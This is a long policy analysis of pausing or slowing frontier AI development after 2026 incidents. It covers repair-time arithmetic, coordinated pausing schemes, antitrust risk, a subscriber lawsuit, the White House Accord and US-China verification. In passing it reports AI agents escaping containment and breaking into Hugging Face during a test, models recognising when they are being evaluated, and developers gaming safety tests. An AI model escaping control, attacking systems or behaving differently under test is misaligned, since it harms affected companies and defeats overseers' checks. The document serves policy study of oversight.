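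Suppose a developer has a lead of 13 weeks, takes two weeks to recognise a fault, and needs six weeks for each round of finding the cause, changing the training, retraining and testing. If one round is enough, the developer finishes after eight weeks, with five weeks of its lead left. Two rounds take the total to 14 weeks, so the rival catches up a week before the repair is finished. The next table varies these assumptions.

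| Lead (weeks) | Time to recognise the fault | Time per round | Full rounds possible | Weeks left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 21 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The second row uses the time OpenAI took to recognise its problem in the summer. At that speed, the developer would use up most of its lead before starting the repair and could not finish even one round. Saving one week on recognition, as in the third row, makes room for a second round. That week may be much easier to save than a week of retraining.

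One round of repairs is often not enough, judging by OpenAI's three attempts at containment. If each round had an even chance of success, two rounds would repair the model three times out of four.

This arithmetic usually overstates how much of its lead a developer loses by stopping. It counts no progress during the repair, although other work continued during the halts of 2026. It also leaves out the possibility that the rival has to stop for the same fault, and several developers found similar faults that summer. A developer that uses up its lead can still finish the repair. It loses first place, but that may be acceptable if the alternative is to go on training a model that attacks other companies.

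A 90-day wait would use up almost all of a 13-week lead. A year or two is far longer than any lead that these comparisons suggest, so no company could take that much time alone and expect to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore argues for coordinated pacing, which he says would let companies do the work without giving up their commercial position or the American lead.

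### How much time does a wait really buy?

A delay in one activity does not postpone dangerous capabilities by the same amount. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose computer model simulates how quickly AI might take over AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the effect of each measure:

- Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.
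- Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.
- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a developer would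 have to hold back every new model for nearly six months to delay superintelligence by a year.

All these figures are medians or single results from one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high. Still, the explanation makes sense. A pretraining delay lets researchers keep experimenting, while a wait imposed on every new model slows each step by which AI speeds up its own development.

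Anthropic delayed the run to improve its security and alignment before training the next model, and it gets the full six weeks for that. The estimate of two or three days means only that Anthropic should not expect the rest of the world to have six more weeks before dangerous models arrive.

### What is the extra time for?

Amodei argues that slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He also warns that pacing AI development must not become an empty exercise.

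The point about 2023 is partly fair. Nobody could have used a pause then to find out why large groups of agents join an attack. But a pause could have given governments time to set up inspections, or companies time to secure their networks, and neither requires advanced models to study. Amodei also gives public deliberation as a reason to want more time. When an audit finds that a model is good at hacking, other companies may do the most useful work by repairing their own software before attackers get a similar model.

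Critics of Amodei's second essay mostly agree that the time needs a purpose, but think he asks for too little of it. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. He calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous". He thinks many years are needed, far more than the American lead over China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

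Amodei replies in advance that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that companies can build powerful AI safely without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

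A few weeks of concentrated work has produced better containment and, apparently, better-behaved models. This supports Amodei's view for faults that researchers can already see and measure. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a year or two would be enough for models far more capable than today's. Developers still don't know which repairs will carry over to the next model, and they could spend some of the extra time finding out.

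## Can companies agree to stop together, or be made to?

If every developer stopped together, they could spend a year on repairs without any of them falling behind. But asking them to stop has not worked. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter calling on every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

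### A pause triggered by a failed test

Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed something narrower than a general moratorium. Under their scheme, developers would carry on as usual until a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models.
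3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. The others strengthen their own safeguards where necessary.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach a safety threshold.

The pause would also affect products already on sale, because developers would have to restrict access to similar models. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so participants would have to keep the weights of all their frontier models private. They would also hold back research papers that could help others build the same ability. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether the research itself should stop.

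In 2026, rivals did much less than this scheme would have required. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic paused some work because of what it found in its own records. Under the scheme, it would have paused similar work as soon as it heard about OpenAI's models. The earlier pause would have made little difference at Anthropic, which soon found incidents of its own, but it could matter a great deal at a company that searched its records slowly or not at all.

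The scheme's biggest gap is that it doesn't define "similar" models. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or compute, but leave the definition to later research. If any model of about the same size counts as similar, one failed test could stop the whole industry, but if the training data also has to match, it might stop only the developer whose model failed. Models can also share a fault without resembling each other much. For example, Irregular's faulty test environments affected models from several developers.

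Alaga and Schuett also designed the scheme for dangerous capabilities and left misalignment for later. The scheme would need to be extended to cover a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because of the model's behavior.

### Pressure, contract, auditor or law

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. The last column of the table summarizes the legal analysis in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

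| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
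| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Uncertain |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | None |

The halts of 2026 were voluntary. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to a voluntary one, because public pressure may be weaker than the attraction of money and prestige, and because a company that runs its own tests can run them so that its models pass.

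A contract would bind the companies to pause together, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty. A penalty tied to revenue might be large enough to deter that. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign such a contract and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could instead make pausing a condition of membership.

"Coordinated Pausing", a 2023 paper, describes a shared auditor as the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Each developer would let the same auditor test its models and tell the other developers if one failed. They would then all pause, and resume only with the auditor's permission. The paper identified only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, which has since become METR.

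METR has since tested four companies' internal models in a single exercise, which gave it much of the necessary access, but it has no authority to order a halt. Irregular showed by accident how the warnings might work when it told its clients about the faulty test environments, and each client then decided for itself what to do. A shared tester can evidently spread a warning quickly, but the scheme also requires the companies to promise in advance to act on it.

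Companies may hesitate to give one auditor that much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. They could hire different auditors, but those auditors would have trouble agreeing on a common threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. The testing can be dangerous too. Alaga and Schuett compare some of it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of this sort.

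A law requiring companies to stop would give the strongest assurance that they comply, and it is the only option in which an elected government takes part in the decision. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face such a law. But passing one takes time, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a government that favours the industry may not enforce it.

### False alarms, gamed tests and restarting

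A false alarm does more damage in a joint scheme because it stops everyone. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm per test. A developer that pauses only for its own results has about an 8% chance of a needless pause in a given year. If it also pauses for the others' results, any of the twenty tests can stop it, and the chance rises to about 33%.

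Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, even though a higher threshold makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass. They also worry that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a justified warning. Repeating a failed test before notifying rivals would remove some false alarms, but it would delay the warning by a few days when the danger was real.

A leading company could raise a false alarm to trigger a pause and hold back its competitors. It would have to pause its own similar models too, but it would keep its lead. Alaga and Schuett think that open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make this risky, because several teams would probably have to know about the deception.

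It may be easier to cheat on the test itself. A developer could train a model to do well on the test without making it any safer, or have one version tested and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023, for example, was not the version OpenAI released. Auditors could keep the test questions secret, use human testers who change their approach as they go, and compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released parameters. By 2026, however, models often recognised that they were being tested, and secret questions are not enough to prevent that.

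The scheme is vaguest about how a pause ends. Alaga and Schuett suggest that restarting should require harder and more varied tests than those that triggered the pause, but they set no standard and expect that whoever makes the decision will need some discretion. Developers whose models never failed will probably want to restart first. The second escape at OpenAI, a month after the company announced its repairs, is a good reason to require the harder tests.

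Progress could also continue during the pause. Researchers might improve their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once to a large model when the pause ended, causing a sudden jump in capability. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the compute and data available for safety research during a pause, but this would also slow work on fixing the danger that led to the pause.

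Anthropic has raised some of the same difficulties. In a mid-2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes the essay's requirement that a credible pause specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

### Why a joint halt can break the law

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing. If the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can all charge more for it because their customers have nowhere else to go. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US antitrust law, therefore prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". An agreement between competitors to limit their output is one of the clearest examples. Developers who agree to stop building and releasing models would also be limiting their output, and a court might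 never consider that their reasons were very different from the bakers'.

American courts judge such agreements in one of two main ways. In most antitrust cases they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the particular agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, or automatically, even if the companies had a good reason.

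The Supreme Court has made exceptions to the automatic rule, including one for American college sports, because teams can't hold a competition unless they agree on its rules. Felstead thinks developers with a shared auditor could make a similar argument, especially if the auditor used objective tests and had little discretion. The comparison is not very close, though, because a developer can make its own model safer without its competitors' agreement.

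Even if courts judged agreements to stop case by case, they might still strike them down. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

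The legal risk depends mostly on whether there is an agreement. A developer that really decides on its own to pause has not agreed to anything, even if the public pressed it to stop. A company that stops because a law requires it is not conspiring with its rivals either. A contract between developers carries the most legal risk, because it puts the restriction in writing.

Experts disagree about whether using a shared auditor would avoid antitrust problems. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust specialists, expected that it would if each company signed a separate agreement with the auditor. Felstead is more cautious, because one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Felstead's caution seems right, since using an auditor doesn't change what the companies have promised to do.

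Antitrust law makes an effective pause harder to arrange. Developers will trust a joint pause more if each has promised to stop, must report its failures, lets others check on it and faces a penalty for cheating. Felstead observes that those same features would help prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

Unspoken coordination may partly avoid the antitrust problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back together without a contract because each watches the other and speeds up again if the other does. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such coordination as a violation in itself. But the companies have to see what their rivals are doing, and telling each other their development plans could create a new antitrust problem. They would probably be safer publishing the information or giving it to a regulator.

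One company's promise can also become an agreement later. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a careful, "value-aligned" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. Felstead considers stopping a decision OpenAI could make alone, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help. OpenAI has left the details to case-by-case agreements, so nobody can say when the promise would take effect.

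Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might avoid the risk of facing one. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett warn that merely discussing plans to pause might break it.

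The government could reduce this uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into issuing new ones. Felstead would like the agencies to explain when a safety pause would be judged case by case. The most complete solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, but in June Felstead saw no sign of one. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

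### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of making an illegal deal to slow AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

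The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs say these exchanges amounted to an agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

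The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies governed its safety. This is a serious argument even for someone who wants AI to slow down, since companies that agree on their own pace can choose one that suits them.

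It's less clear that the companies agreed to do anything. Hassabis left the details open, and OpenAI and Google both kept releasing models that autumn. Those releases hardly look like a joint slowdown, but they may not settle the case. In criminal antitrust cases, according to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the offence, whether or not anyone carries it out. But the subscribers' case is civil, and they also have to deal with the rule that companies may respond to each other's public behaviour without conspiring.

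Huamani wrote the day after the filing, when none of the companies had responded to requests for comment. The case was then an accusation, with no ruling on whether the replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement.

Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude against competitors.

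If the waiver were only a Justice Department promise not to prosecute, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. To be properly protected, the companies would need Congress to change the law. Anthropic could take all of its November measures alone, and Amodei described them as "voluntary and unilateral". He didn't give antitrust law as the reason, but even these plaintiffs accept this kind of restraint.

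### What the White House Accord requires

Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four defendants signed a safety agreement at the White House, along with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

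- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
- **An internal checking team.** It verifies that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

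The accord is not legally binding. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes its contents as voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

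None of the four layers requires a company to halt. The closest requirement is to fix problems, but a company can do that while it continues to train the model or sells an earlier version. One signatory's bad result also doesn't oblige the others to do anything.

The accord could still be useful. If a signatory has no outside auditor a year from now, journalists and employees can point that out, although they will find it much harder to judge how good an auditor is. The board committee could also matter in a dispute, because it would hear about a danger from people outside the ordinary chain of command.

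The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Setting standards carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on when to stop, since American law already treats bodies that develop standards case by case, as Felstead explains. But the accord is not a law requiring a pause, so it probably gives the companies little protection if they discuss slowing down together at those meetings.

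### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei put embedded evaluators first in a three-part plan. Democratic governments would then work with the industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. The order makes sense, because a government can't control the speed of development if it learns about a model only when it launches. An evaluator with an employee's access could see an unreleased model in use and learn what the company plans to train next.

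Anthropic has already taken this step, and Amodei writes that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. He slightly overstates what the accord asks for, since an outside auditor can meet its terms without working inside the company every day.

Embedded evaluators could supply much of the evidence needed for a joint pause. If METR had staff inside every leading developer, they could confirm that a training run had stopped. But they shouldn't tell one company what another is planning, since that could pass on commercial information that antitrust law protects. They could avoid this by reporting to a regulator, or by publishing only whether each company had complied. Every outsider with access also gives thieves another route to the model, a risk Alaga and Schuett raise about auditors in general.

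While evaluation remains voluntary, it is up to the company's own management to act on any danger an evaluator finds. Amodei now wants Congress to change this.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei outlined a possible law in November, based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models. Anthropic has long supported such a requirement for models on commercial release.
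2. **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would test the models, so the public would not depend only on the developer's own account.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily would become part of the law.
4. **Speed limits.** These are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is one such limit.
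5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities without stopping development altogether.

The outline includes government power to block risky training. This would be a major change from 2026, when every company that halted also decided how long to stay stopped. A legal requirement would also solve the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with each other.

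The waiting period has an advantage over a power to block individual runs because it would apply to every developer with a much stronger model, so a careful company would not fall behind its American rivals by observing it. It also wouldn't require anyone to prove that a particular model was dangerous. If a government blocks one company's run, competitors can continue similar ones unless it blocks those too. The law Alaga and Schuett proposed addresses this by having the regulator alert the other developers and ask them to suspend similar work.

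### The leaked bill

A month before Amodei set out these principles, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

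Their criticism of the court test is persuasive. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level. That was a sensible reason for caution but would be poor evidence of imminent catastrophe. GPT-6.1 Astra's misbehaviour was even further from meeting the test. If the government had needed to prove imminent catastrophe, it probably could not have ordered any of the halts that companies made voluntarily in 2026.

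There is a case for having a court review a government order to stop. Such an order could cost a company billions of dollars, and a government might use it to punish a company it disliked or to help a favoured rival. A judge offers some protection against that. But the court could allow a halt without proof that a catastrophe is imminent. For example, Congress could allow a short halt on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it.

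If evaluators needed a licence, a slow licensing system might exclude some of the few organisations that can test frontier models well. But without licensing, a developer could look for an evaluator that was easy to satisfy. When Alaga and Schuett considered a market with several competing auditors, they assumed that a government would license or approve the auditors.

Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten. California already requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a loosely drafted federal law could remove existing duties while adding weak new ones.

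### Who benefits, and who decides?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford evaluators, audits and long waits far more easily than small competitors can, so they might welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Anthropic would also help write the rules for its own industry.

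The charge that the rules would protect the big companies doesn't show that the rules are wrong. A waiting period for much stronger models would fall mainly on the leading companies, because they build those models, and Congress could exempt smaller developers until their models reached a dangerous level. Trump's objection is also hard to reconcile with his adviser's. Huamani reports that Trump asked why AI leaders wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. Weak rules could protect the big companies and strict ones could ruin them, but the same rules are unlikely to do both.

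Capture can also mean that companies make the rules too weak, which is the danger Alaga and Schuett meant when they warned about lobbying. The leaked bill is better evidence for this complaint than for the one about newcomers, because its court test would make the government's strongest power hard to use against anyone, including Anthropic.

Both complaints are partly about who should decide when AI development stops. Companies know the most about their models, but they profit from continuing, and a private agreement gives the public no say. An elected government has a better claim to make the decision, though it needs reliable information and may have its own reasons to keep development going. The Trump administration, for example, wants American labs to stay ahead of China, and a regulator under such an administration might never order a halt even if it had the power to.

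## Can countries agree to a delay and check each other?

A law passed in Washington could make American developers wait, but Moonshot and other Chinese companies could carry on. Anthropic raised this problem on 4 June 2026, in the essay on joint pauses by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute. Quartz reports that they wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They wrote that a real slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check that the others had stopped.

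Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, agrees with Clark and Favaro's warning but points out that their analysis never mentions China. He thinks a global pause can't be achieved without China, and that China is unlikely to join.

### What an agreement would have to contain

Countries that wanted to delay together would have to agree on at least the five points below. The last column gives the extra difficulty when auditors in one country find the danger and another country has to act on it.

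| Part | What the countries have to settle | If the finding comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding starts the delay | A government that can't repeat the test may suspect a trick |
| Scope | Which models and activities stop | The delay has to cover models that the auditors never saw |
| Checking | How each country confirms that the others have stopped | The audit gives no evidence about foreign data centres |
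| Response to cheating | What the others may do about a violation | The accused can reply that the original finding was false |
| End | What has to happen before work restarts | The country that found the danger could keep its rivals waiting |

The trigger is difficult because countries can't test each other's models on equal terms. The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and anyone can repeat such tests because Moonshot published the model's parameters. Chinese auditors can't do the same with Claude. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said the company bars access from China and from majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. If American auditors announced that a new Claude model could shut down a power grid, Beijing couldn't test the claim itself.

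A dangerous capability is also a poor trigger for a delay because a government may want it. Goldstein writes that Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The American government was trying to keep a dangerous capability away from foreigners, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to join a delay.

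Misalignment is a more promising shared trigger for a delay. Neither government gains from a model that breaks into its own developer's network, as OpenAI's agents did. But misalignment is harder to prove to a sceptic, because a model's behaviour changes with its instructions and the model may recognise when it is being tested.

Countries could get around some of this if a foreign finding required them to test their own models instead of halting immediately. They would agree on the tests beforehand, run the same test within a few weeks of another country reporting a failure, and stop if their own models failed too. Anthropic did something similar in July after OpenAI's disclosure. But each country would be judging its own models, so the others would still want a way to check the results.

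Disagreement over what a delay should cover is partly about who gains. Suppose China is three months behind the United States, and both countries agree that nobody may train a model above today's best level for six months. Chinese companies could catch up to that level in the first three months without breaking the agreement. If both countries instead stopped all frontier training, the gap would remain, and China would have little reason to agree. The basic terms are also unsettled. Before the talks of September 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start by discussing what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

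### The July letter

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July asked for much less than a delay. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Willison noted that the number of signatures had grown to 1,324 by early August. Axios reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

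The letter's signatories wanted to prepare for coordination later, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They did not ask anyone to slow down and named no trigger or date, which helps to explain how people with very different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather have the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow development, though it gives little reason to think they would agree on when to use it.

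### The hotline and the summits

Two months later the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other. Late on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence. China's State Council confirmed the deal in almost the same words but kept the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

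Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The Americans had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. It's therefore impossible to say whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified. Even if it had, a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself was slow to connect its agents with the attack.

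Either country could use the hotline to send news that leads to a delay, but neither has promised to act on a message. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wanted no such promise. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

The next steps were also modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. If both countries used the same tests, a finding in one would mean more in the other. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*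 (2026).

Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement is about how commanders use AI, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents, which attacked a company during a test that no army was running.

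### Britain and the United Nations

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Disclosure and independent checks would help a country decide whether to act on an audit finding from another country. But the plan includes no agreed delay, and Stan reported in September that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

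The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could provide findings that come from neither Washington nor Beijing. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel called the incident an early warning of one route to losing human control. The panel added that safeguards designed today may fail once models can understand and plan around them, and that preventing a critical incident now does not ensure that more capable models can be controlled.

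China could accept such a finding without trusting an American auditor. But the brief came two months after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack, and the panel gives scientific advice and can't order an inspection or a halt. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN process on verification and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Kratsios has already rejected anything resembling "a globalist scheme of control".

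### Four ways of checking

**Counting chips.** Training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Goldstein notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. Countries could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. But the register would miss chips that had already been smuggled, and China is building its own chips. To count honestly, China would have to declare chips that American export controls are supposed to keep out, which might expose the people who supplied them. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which the Commerce Department restricted further on 16 November, so a count by country could miss much of what they use. Even a complete count would not show what the chips were being used for.

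Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. Satellite images and electricity records can help inspectors find them and estimate their size. But developers use the same machines to train models and to serve customers, so if a company halted training, its power use might hardly fall. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it consists of running the model.

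**Reporting large training runs.** Developers would tell a regulator before any training run above a certain amount of computation. The United States set that level at 10²⁶ operations in an October 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Reporting takes little work and reveals few secrets, but it depends on the developer's honesty. A developer can also split one run into several that each stay below the level. Some dangers also arise outside large training runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and developers would not have to report evaluations under this rule.

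Inspectors on site can read a company's records, question its staff and look at what its computers are doing. They could catch much of what the other methods miss. But governments would worry that foreign inspectors were spies, since an inspector who saw enough to confirm a halt might also learn how to build the model or help someone steal it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators avoid some of this problem because the company chose them, but that would also give Beijing less reason to trust them. Inspectors from a neutral country might be acceptable to both sides, but they too would see only the sites they had been told about or had found themselves.

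The methods work better together. Inspectors can use a chip register to work out how many machines to expect, and they can check whether a reported run has stopped. A country that wanted to cheat would need chips missing from the register, a building nobody had noticed, and staff who kept quiet. It might still manage that on a small scale, and the next section covers how much a small project could achieve as training becomes cheaper.

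### The missile treaty of 1987

Clark pointed to the history of nuclear diplomacy as a reason for hope, Quartz reported, because bitter rivals had managed to limit their weapons. His company's essay cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, agreeing to give up all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They arranged the checking as follows:

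1. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations.
2. Inspectors visited the listed sites to compare the count with what was there.
3. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years, while the other side's inspectors watched.
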